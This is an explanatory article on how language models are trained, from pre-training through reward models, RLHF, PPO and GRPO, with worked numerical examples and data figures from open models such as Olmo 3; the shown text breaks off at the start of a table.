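# How human preference ratings change what a language model says, and whether the rated examples stay in it

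## What does a language model do before anyone rates its answers?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which their developers build in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, developers adjust the network using trillions of words of existing text. Near the end, in preference fine-tuning, they adjust it again using judgements of its answers. Typically, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The best-known preference fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

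Preference fine-tuning changes what a model writes, even on prompts that no rater saw. The ratings act on probabilities that the model already assigns to text before anyone rates its answers. Those probabilities affect both how a few hundred thousand judgements can have such a wide effect and whether the judged examples remain in the network afterwards.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Instella-MoE, an open model, has a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*).

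Given a prompt, the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), describes the standard design. The prompt passes through a stack of layers, the last layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, and a final multiplication turns that list into logits. These calculations all use the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A mid-sized model has billions of weights and uses the same ones for every prompt.

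A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function does the conversion. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has shrunk to three tokens, with logits made up for the purpose:

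| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Sydney | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| a | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token. If the logit for "Canberra" rose from 2 to 3, its probability would rise to 0.844, and the probability of "Sydney" would fall to 0.114 even though its logit stayed the same.

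To write a response, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the text before that token. If "Canberra" has probability 0.665, a full stop after it 0.9, and the end marker after that 0.8, the complete response "Canberra." has probability 0.665 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.479. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, here −0.408 − 0.105 − 0.223 = −0.736.

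These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. If every token in a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, the model produces that exact answer less than once in a billion draws on average. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses to a given prompt. The number of possible responses is enormous. Instella-MoE's vocabulary allows more than 16 billion sequences of just two tokens. No computer writes out the full distribution, which exists only in the sense that the weights determine the probability of any given response.

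The sampling program also affects the output, because it can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits and makes the most likely token more probable. In the Australian example, a temperature of 0.6, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used for the chat tests in *Olmo 3*, raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.665 to about 0.82. Unlike training, this changes only how the program draws from the model and not the weights, so a user can undo it at once.

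### One step of pre-training

Pre-training needs no raters because the training program can check each prediction against the text itself. At each position in a document, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program looks up which token came next. The program then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the document continues with "Canberra", the loss at that position is −log 0.665 ≈ 0.408. If it had continued with "Sydney", the loss would have been 1.408. A low total loss over the training text means that the model gave high probability to what people wrote. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the log-likelihood, which is how Xiao and Zhu state the objective.

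To reduce the loss, the program needs to find out how it responds to a small change in each logit. That takes two lines of calculus. Write t for the actual next token, the target. Putting the softmax formula into −log pₜ gives

L = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. The first term contributes −1 when i is the target and nothing otherwise. So

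∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token (a "one-hot" list). The gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. Gradient descent moves against it. Here is one step in the example, with "Canberra" as the target and a step size of 1 applied directly to the logits:

| Token | Probability | Target | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
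|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.665 | 1 | −0.335 | 2.335 | 0.772 |
| Sydney | 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.159 |
| a | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.068 |

The loss drops from 0.408 to 0.258. The correction is larger when the prediction is more wrong. If the model had already given "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, the word's logit would have moved by only 0.01.

In a real network the logits are not free to move by themselves, because the weights produce them. The program carries the error signal back through the layers with the chain rule and adjusts each weight θ in proportion to its share in the error:

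θ ← θ − η Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∂zᵢ/∂θ

The factor η is the learning rate, which developers keep small. Plain gradient descent uses only this rule, but working systems also rescale the steps in various ways and average over many positions before each update. For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, Ettinger and colleagues set the peak learning rate at 0.0003 and put about 4 million tokens into each batch. Training on 5.93 trillion tokens therefore took roughly one and a half million updates.

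After each update, the training program discards the batch from the computer's working memory, and the only trace left in the model is a slight change in its weights. The developers still have the files on disk (the Olmo team published theirs), but the model has no link to them and does not look anything up in them when it writes. At every later stage, the program likewise uses an example response or a rated pair to adjust the weights, then discards it. The same text may be used more than once. Olmo 3's pre-training made a single pass over its data mix, in which some documents appear repeatedly, while supervised fine-tuning made two passes. Although the model doesn't store the text as text, its weights may still be able to reproduce it. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, treat it as well established that models memorise part of their training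 data.

### Many voices in one model

The model that comes out of pre-training is the base model. What it does with a question can surprise anyone who has only used a chat assistant. Take the prompt "My tooth has been hurting for three days. What should I do?" The following continuations are invented, but each is the sort of text that a base model trained on web pages might produce:

- "See a dentist this week, and go sooner if your face starts to swell."
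- "Clove oil. My grandmother swore by it and never saw a dentist in her life."
- "I've tried ibuprofen but it wears off after a few hours. Thanks in advance!"
- "lol just get the pliers"
- "(a) Ignore it. (b) Make an appointment. (c) Eat more sugar. Discuss your choice with a partner."

The first is good advice. In the third, the model keeps writing as the patient, and in the last it turns the prompt into a language exercise. The model is working normally in every case. The web includes text by helpful professionals, confident amateurs, jokers and textbook writers, and a sentence about toothache could plausibly come from any of them.

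If the same context appears a hundred times in the training text, and the next token is "See" in 50 cases, "Clove" in 30 and "lol" in 20, the average gradient for each token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus the token's share of the cases. This average reaches zero when the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Longer contexts rarely recur word for word, so the network has to work from similar ones and matches the proportions only approximately. Training still pushes the model toward the mix of continuations that people wrote, in the proportions in which they wrote them. The loss contains no term for whether a continuation is true, kind or useful.

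A language model computes each token's probability from the tokens before it, so the rest of an answer tends to match the voice of its opening. After "lol", a careful account of dental abscesses is improbable. A user can exploit this by writing an opening that makes the voice they want likely. In one of Xiao and Zhu's templates, a sentence is followed by the line "Question: Is this sentence grammatically correct?" and then "Answer:", which makes a fitting "Yes" or "No" a probable next token. The prompt does this without changing the weights, so much of the ability to answer questions must already be in the base model, even though its default voice is unreliable.

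Recent base models are less erratic than the toothache list suggests. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of base training to prepare the model for the later stages, and Barbero and colleagues note that this is increasingly common. A "base model" of 2025 or 2026 has therefore usually been trained on many questions followed by proper answers, and pre-training is less distinct from the later stages than the names imply.

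### The order of the stages, and how much data each one uses

After base training, developers first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to imitate written example responses. Xiao and Zhu describe the loss as the same cross-entropy used in base training, but counted only on the response tokens, not the prompt tokens. SFT on questions with direct answers makes the model answer by default, so it becomes unlikely to continue a question in the voice of the patient who writes "Thanks in advance!"

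SFT can't compare responses. Its gradient pushes up the one response in the training example and pushes down every other token in proportion to its current probability, regardless of what that token might have led to. In the example above, "a" lost probability along with "Sydney", although "a" could have opened the true sentence "The capital of Australia is a planned city called Canberra." SFT also leaves many choices open. Xiao and Zhu illustrate this with four answers sampled from a fine-tuned model to the question of how to live a more environmentally friendly life. One recommends an electric car or a bicycle, another owning less, another going off-grid, and another buying from local farms. All four are fluent and on topic, so someone has to judge which is better. Preference fine-tuning uses such comparisons to update the weights, starting from a score rather than from a known next token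 as in pre-training.

Olmo 3 is a convenient case for the quantities because its developers published the data for every stage. These are the figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, the version for ordinary chat:

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected mathematics, code, question answering, some instruction data | 100 billion tokens |
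| Long-context extension | Long documents, with some mid-training data | 50 billion tokens |
| SFT with written-out reasoning | Prompts with example responses | 2,268,468 examples |
| SFT with direct answers | Prompts with example responses | 2,152,112 examples |
| Preference fine-tuning | Prompts, each with a better and a worse response | 259,922 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers a program or another model scores | 171,950 prompts |

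SFT has two rows because the team started the Instruct model from a version already trained to reason at length, after finding that this improved the results. For the preference stage, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate scoring model.

The lower rows are in examples and the upper rows are in tokens, so they are hard to compare. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives both amounts in tokens. The Olmo 3 family was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training and 45 billion, under 1% of that number, in everything after base training. SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pre-training, a further 3.2 trillion in between, and 37.5 billion after base training, which is an even smaller share. The preference pairs are only a part of the tokens used after base training.

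Other open models go through the same stages in the same order, with different amounts of data. Instella-MoE, from September 2026, was pre-trained on 7.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 100 billion, then went through a long-context extension, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, had 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 reinforcement-learning prompts, according to Barbero and colleagues. Olmo 3 had fewer preference pairs but more than twice as many SFT examples. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO results did not keep improving as they added pairs, and they tuned the size of the preference set like any other setting.

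Human raters did not choose between the responses in the 259,922 pairs. For many pairs, the team used a response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as the better one and a response from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the worse one, assuming the large model's answer would usually be superior. For others, a GPT model judged the responses. The figures therefore show how much comparison data a current open model uses, but give little indication of how many human judgements went into it.

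## How does a human rating become a number that training can use?

A rater's click on the better of two responses records a preference, but no score or correction, and usually no reason. In RLHF, developers use many such clicks to train a second network, the reward model, which can then give any response a numerical score.

### What raters record

The method began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. "Equal" counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs that contractors couldn't compare. Other groups had trained systems on human comparisons, but in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues made the approach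 practical for deep networks by requesting feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Raters picked the best of four continuations of a text instead of scoring each one, because people had struggled to give consistent scores in early experiments. After training on 5,000 choices about style, the new model produced continuations that raters preferred to the original's 86% of the time. Summaries were harder, and with 60,000 choices the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their raters more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons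 between pairs of summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the use of human ratings to general instructions with InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

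Rating forms have become more varied since then. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and eight-point scales that leave out the tie. Developers often reduce these answers to a winner and a loser before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Chat services also collect ratings from their users, either by showing two responses side by side or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single response. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't compare responses, and some training methods can use it directly. Some services use these user ratings only to evaluate their models.

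A pairwise rating records only that the rater preferred one response to the other one shown. Suppose a rater compares two of the toothache answers from the previous section, "lol just get the pliers" and the one that recommends clove oil. The clove oil answer wins, though it would probably lose to the one that advises seeing a dentist. Lambert points out that a comparison can be useful even when every response to the prompt is wrong. The reward model has to learn a common scale from many such comparisons.

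### From a choice to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a different final step. Ouyang and colleagues started from their supervised fine-tuned model and replaced the layer that turns the network's last list of numbers into logits with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The network reads a prompt x and a complete response y, and outputs a single number, r(x, y). It needs comparatively few ratings because pre-training already gave it language ability. It can also be smaller than the model it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights for all their policies, including the one with 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable.

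At first the new layer has random weights and the scores mean nothing. To fit them to the ratings, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the preferred response w has score r_w and the rejected response l has score r_l, the predicted probability that a rater prefers w is

P(w beats l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

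where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). This is the softmax function again, with two responses in place of a vocabulary of tokens. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A gap of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

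L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Its derivatives with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite:

∂L/∂r_w = −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l))  and  ∂L/∂r_l = 1 − σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the scores are 1.2 for the preferred response and 0.2 for the other. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability is 0.731, the loss is 0.313 and each derivative has size 0.269. One step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, raises the first to 1.469 and lowers the second to −0.069. The predicted probability rises to 0.823 and the loss falls to 0.195. If the rater had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.313 and the derivatives 0.731, so the correction would have been nearly three times as large.

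Raters often disagree about a pair. If a share q of them prefers response A, the average derivative reaches zero when σ(r_A − r_B) = q. A gap of 1 is therefore correct when 73.1% of raters prefer A. The gap measures how reliably people choose A over B, not how much better they think A is. A slight improvement that everyone notices produces a larger gap than a big one that only 60% of raters care about. To allow for careless clicks, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap.

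The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a score of zero doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the answers their contractors wrote averaged 0.

Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When they shuffled the pairs together as if each were independent, the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

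### Scoring a response that nobody rated

The same weights produce every score, so training on a single comparison also changes the scores of responses that no rater has seen. Suppose the network's last list has only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), where h₁ is high for answers that send the reader to a professional and h₂ is high for answers that suggest a home remedy. Real lists have thousands of numbers, few of which have such clear meanings. In this example, the score is 1.2 × h₁ + 0.2 × h₂, and one update changes only those two weights.

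The rater prefers the dentist answer to the clove oil answer. With a step size of 1, the first weight rises by 0.269 and the second falls by the same amount. The table also includes two unrated answers to a different prompt, about a swollen ankle.

| Response | Rating | h | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See a dentist this week" | Preferred | (1, 0) | 1.200 | 1.469 |
| "Clove oil" | Rejected | (0, 1) | 0.200 | −0.069 |
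| "Get the ankle X-rayed" | None | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.980 | 1.168 |
| "Rub vinegar on the ankle" | None | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.300 | 0.085 |

The gap between the two ankle answers has grown from 0.68 to 1.08, although the rating was about teeth. In general, the score of an unrated response u changes by

Δr_u = η (1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) (h_w − h_l) · h_u

where η is the step size and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The important factor is h_w − h_l. Whatever the two rated responses have in common cancels out, so if both are polite, the comparison teaches the reward model nothing about politeness. Whatever distinguishes them gets credit, including features that the rater never considered, such as length. In a real reward model, the earlier layers change too and the lists themselves shift, so the formula is only exact for the last layer.

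### How well the scores predict people

The standard test of a reward model uses pairs it did not train on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of these pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with half credit for ties. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted which response a rater would prefer 72.4% of the time for raters whose choices had helped train them, and 69.6% of the time for other raters. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular contractors. They matched a rater's choice nearly as often as the raters agreed with one another, which was 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar result on news articles with a reward model trained only on summaries of Reddit posts. Its accuracy was 66.5%,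 and raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

A reward model can match a rater's choices more often than two raters match each other, which InstructGPT's raters did 72.6% of the time. Suppose that on every pair of responses, each rater independently has the same probability q of choosing the more popular one. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.726 when q is about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the popular response would therefore match an individual rater about 84% of the time. At the other extreme, if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 72.6%. The real limit for InstructGPT's raters was probably somewhere in between.

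Recent reward models differ widely in how often they agree with people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested eight earlier open models on a benchmark of real human preferences, and the models picked the human favourite in 59% to 64% of pairs. The same models scored 89% to 95% on RewardBench, an older and widely used test, so a high benchmark score can be a poor guide to agreement with people. The main 8-billion-weight Skywork model reached 77.3% on the human preferences, and an experimental version reached 79.8%. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model predicted the human winner in 71.5% to 87.5% of pairs, depending on the subject, and a public one did so in 57.3% to 70.8%. Both did best on mathematics. The samples were small, with 120 to 376 pairs per subject, and excluded ties, which makes the task easier.

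Other benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer. In most of the tests in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), reward models had to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The main Skywork model had the highest average, 84.1. It scored 98.4 at spotting answers that stayed on topic, but 66.3 at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Malik and colleagues avoided using human preferences to define the right answers because preferences are subjective, so their results don't show how well a reward model predicts what people prefer.

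Reward models are less accurate at predicting what a particular person wants. The best reward model in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) chose the response that followed a user's own criteria in 75.94% of pairs. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores of small reward models had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers (1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship). Even trained raters agreed only moderately on those answers. A standard reward model gives each response one score for everybody, so it cannot represent two users who want opposite things from the same prompt.

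### Where the ratings go

In RLHF, the human choices are used only to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts with ranked responses to train the reward model, and a separate set of 31,000 prompts without any human labels to train the policy, the language model that would answer users. For each prompt in the second set, the policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the training program used the score to adjust the policy's weights. This training did not use the ranked responses. DPO instead trains the policy directly on the rated pairs.

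The reward model also uses a small number of ratings to score far more responses than people could read. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million scored responses, which is 400 for every human choice in the style experiments that used 5,000 choices. Nearly all of the feedback the policy received was therefore a prediction of what a rater would have chosen.

The reward model's predictions become less reliable as the policy's responses grow less like the ones that raters compared. Developers can collect new ratings of the policy's latest output and retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did this throughout their work on summarizing Reddit posts. In 71% of comparisons, raters preferred the resulting policy to one whose reward model was trained only on ratings of the original model's output. The extra rounds made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks.

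### How much of the signal is still human

The choices don't have to come from people. In AI feedback, another language model compares the two responses. Developers can also write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a model judge responses against it, so that people decide what counts as good without rating individual answers. Some tasks allow an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program's tests. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with "g". A short program can check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether the poem is any good.

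AI judges are cheap and often agree with people. *TaP* (2025) compared annotators on 300 prompts. Human raters agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and language models agreed with people at a similar or higher rate, up to 90.33%. The language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. But where people are divided, a reward model trained on near-unanimous AI labels will learn a wide score gap instead of the narrow one that human votes would have produced.

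In open projects, people may make few or none of the preference choices. Olmo 3's preference stage used no human choices. The Skywork team used human annotators, who could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar pairs that people had already judged. This first stage, which combined human and model labels, produced about 1 million pairs. A second stage, without human annotation, brought the total to 26 million. At most about 4% of the pairs therefore came from the first stage, and language models had labelled many of those.

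The annotators contributed more than the number of pairs they labelled suggests. In a test on the first round of data collection, Liu and colleagues found that filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The human labels also served as examples for the AI judges and as the standard for finding the reward model's mistakes, so a few careful human judgements may influence a much larger number of automatic ones.

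Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, with no public figure for the leading commercial ones. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many newer teams skip human ratings because of the cost. Larger companies still buy them, along with human-written prompts and difficult tasks. Lambert says a typical contract for human comparisons lasts about six weeks, and counts one worth around $500,000 among the smaller ones.

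## How does the score change the weights?

In pre-training, the text supplies the correct next token, and the chain rule carries the error back to every weight. A reward model supplies only one number for a finished response. The response came from random draws, which have no derivative, so the chain rule can't carry that number back through the response to the policy's weights. The training program instead adjusts the probabilities of the draws, so that responses with good scores become more likely and responses with bad scores less likely. Methods that do this are called policy gradient methods. Ronald Williams published the first, REINFORCE, in 1992.

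### From a score to an update

Once the policy has written one or more responses to a prompt and the reward model has scored them, the program subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the score that the policy usually gets on that prompt. The difference is the advantage, A. It is positive for a response that did better than usual and negative for one that did worse. Finally, the program moves the weights:

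θ ← θ + η A ∇log π(y)

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of giving the response y, η is the learning rate, and ∇ means the derivatives with respect to all the weights. Moving the weights along the gradient ∇log π(y) makes y more probable. The advantage scales the size of this move, and a negative advantage reverses its direction.

The rule follows from trying to raise the expected reward, the average score over everything the policy might write:

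J = Σ π(y) r(y)

The sum runs over all possible responses. A response's score r(y) doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities change when the weights do, and ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). No computer can add up that many terms. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is an average over responses, each weighted by the probability that the policy writes it. The program can estimate it by sampling a few responses from the policy and averaging r(y) ∇log π(y) over them.

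Subtracting a baseline b from every score doesn't change the average update. The extra term is −b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b ∇Σ π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline still matters because the program estimates the average from a few samples. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so if every response to a prompt scored between 10 and 11, an update without a baseline would push strongly towards whichever responses happened to be sampled.

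In practice RLHF also subtracts a KL penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which the calculations here leave out.

### A worked step on three responses

Suppose the policy can give only three answers to the toothache prompt, each with its own logit. The reward is 1 for the dentist answer and 0 for the others, so the expected reward is 0.3, which serves as the baseline. Working out the gradient for each logit gives a short formula, the probability times the advantage:

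∂J/∂zᵢ = πᵢ (rᵢ − J)

One step of size 1 has this effect:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Logit change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clove oil" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.435 |
| "See a dentist this week" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.21 | 0.374 |
| "lol just get the pliers" | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.06 | 0.190 |

The expected reward rises from 0.3 to 0.374. The clove oil and pliers answers lose probability even though their reward was zero, not negative. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the dentist answer's gain has to come from them. Without the baseline, these two answers would contribute nothing to the average gradient, but the logit changes would still be exactly those in the table.

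The table shows the average step. A real program calculates each step from a sample of the policy's responses, so a single step can move a logit in the wrong direction. For example, if the policy writes the clove oil answer, that answer's advantage of −0.3 changes the three logits by −0.15, +0.09 and +0.06, which slightly raises the logit of the pliers answer. Other samples correct this on average. In this example, the baseline cuts the total variance of the logit changes by about half, from 0.164 to 0.079, so the program needs fewer samples for an equally reliable step.

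### What PPO and GRPO add

Writing responses takes a lot of computation, so developers often want more than one update from each batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older policy. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the usual correction, which multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. For example, if the current policy is twice as likely to write a token, the token's advantage is doubled.

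These ratios are a good correction only while the two policies are similar. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues dealt with this in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. With ρ for the ratio, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2. When a response has a positive advantage, raising its probability stops increasing the objective once ρ passes 1.2. When the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops increasing the objective once ρ falls below 0.8. In the toothache example, one step took the dentist answer from 0.3 to 0.374, a ratio of about 1.25, so raising it again in a second step on the same samples would not have increased the objective. Taking the minimum of the two terms keeps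 the gradient from becoming zero when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so PPO can still correct the change. Updates for other responses can
 still move a ratio outside the range, so clipping doesn't strictly limit it.

PPO normally gets its baseline from a second network, the value model or critic, which learns to predict the final score from the text so far. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is also hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic must predict the score at every token. The paper replaces the critic with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided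 by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four toothache answers score 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation 0.628, so the advantages are 1.27, 0.48, −0.32 and −1.43. The third answer has a positive score but loses probability because it scored below the group's mean. It would have gained probability if the other three answers had been worse than it. Shao and colleagues note that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which developers also train on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

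In the DeepSeekMath experiments, the policy wrote 64 responses to each question, and the program made only one update before collecting new ones. The ratio is always 1 at the first update, so the clipping had no effect. Lambert says that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek also used GRPO for the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and two papers from May 2026 still start from it. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) presents GRPO with its KL penalty, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the penalty and replaces the reward model with a rule-based check of the answer. The update has the same form whether the score comes from predicted human preferences or from a program.

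### The same gradient as pre-training, with a different multiplier

Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the gradient for each token's logits is the one-hot list minus the predicted probabilities, just as in pre-training. An RLHF update is a pre-training update on a text that the policy wrote, multiplied by the advantage. Shao and colleagues use this to put several fine-tuning methods into one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. Pre-training fits it too:

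| Training | Who wrote the text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Mostly people | Always 1 |
| SFT | People or another model | Always 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The model after SFT | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |
| PPO and GRPO | The policy, during training | The advantage, positive or negative |

(In GRPO, the KL penalty adds a small term to the coefficient.)

If every advantage were 1, the update would be ordinary imitation of the policy's own samples. The average update would be zero, for the same reason the baseline drops out, but in any particular batch the update would make whatever the policy had just written more likely, good or bad. All of the information about quality is in the differences between advantages.

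It matters that the text comes from the current policy, because fresh samples reflect the mistakes that the policy makes now. Shao and colleagues compared two versions of rejection sampling on a model with 1.3 billion weights. One version trained the model on correct answers it had written before this training began, and the other on correct answers it wrote as training went on. The two did about equally well at first, when the model had barely changed, but the second was clearly ahead later on both mathematics tests.

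A negative advantage marks a response as bad, which pre-training can't do. In the Australian example, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "a" had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the policy writes "Sydney" and the response gets an advantage of −1, one step of size 1 on the logits cuts "Sydney" to 0.076 and raises "Canberra" to 0.858. The update contains no information about which city is the capital. The freed probability goes to "Canberra" because it was already the most likely token, and "Melbourne" would have gained instead if it had been the most likely.

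Shao and colleagues also found that GRPO did better than the second version of rejection sampling, which never trains the model against wrong answers. That fits the idea that training against wrong answers helps, but GRPO also graded answers with a reward model instead of marking them right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative signal.

The signal is also coarser than in pre-training, where every token has its own target. In standard GRPO, all the tokens of a response share one advantage. If a 200-token answer is good overall but has a false sentence in the middle, the update makes the false sentence more likely along with the rest. Only updates from other samples can correct this. A phrase that appears mostly in bad responses becomes less likely over time, while the updates roughly cancel for a phrase that appears equally often in good and bad ones. In the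 same experiments, GRPO improved further when a reward model scored each step of the reasoning and not just the final result.

Pre-training may also show a model the same text several times. DeepSeekMath's base model trained on 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages that held only 120 billion, so it saw that collection about 2.3 times on average. During reinforcement learning, each response was used for only one update. The roughly 144,000 questions could be repeated, but the policy would write new answers each time. A single pass through the questions, with 64 responses to each, would produce about 9.2 million responses. The steps were also smaller, with a learning rate of 0.000001 compared with a peak of 0.00042 when the base model was trained.

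### Responses that the policy never writes

The gradient in the toothache example was the probability times the advantage. The probability matters because the policy has to write a response before it can be scored, so no update can reward a response that the policy never writes. Updates to other responses can still change that response's probability, because they share weights, but the change isn't based on a score for the response itself.

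Even with the exact average gradient and no sampling, training would make slow progress on a rare response. Suppose there are only two responses, the better one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The table shows how many steps of size 1 on the logits it takes for the better response to become the more likely one, compared with how many it takes when SFT trains the model to imitate that response.

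| Starting probability | Steps with the policy gradient | Steps with SFT |
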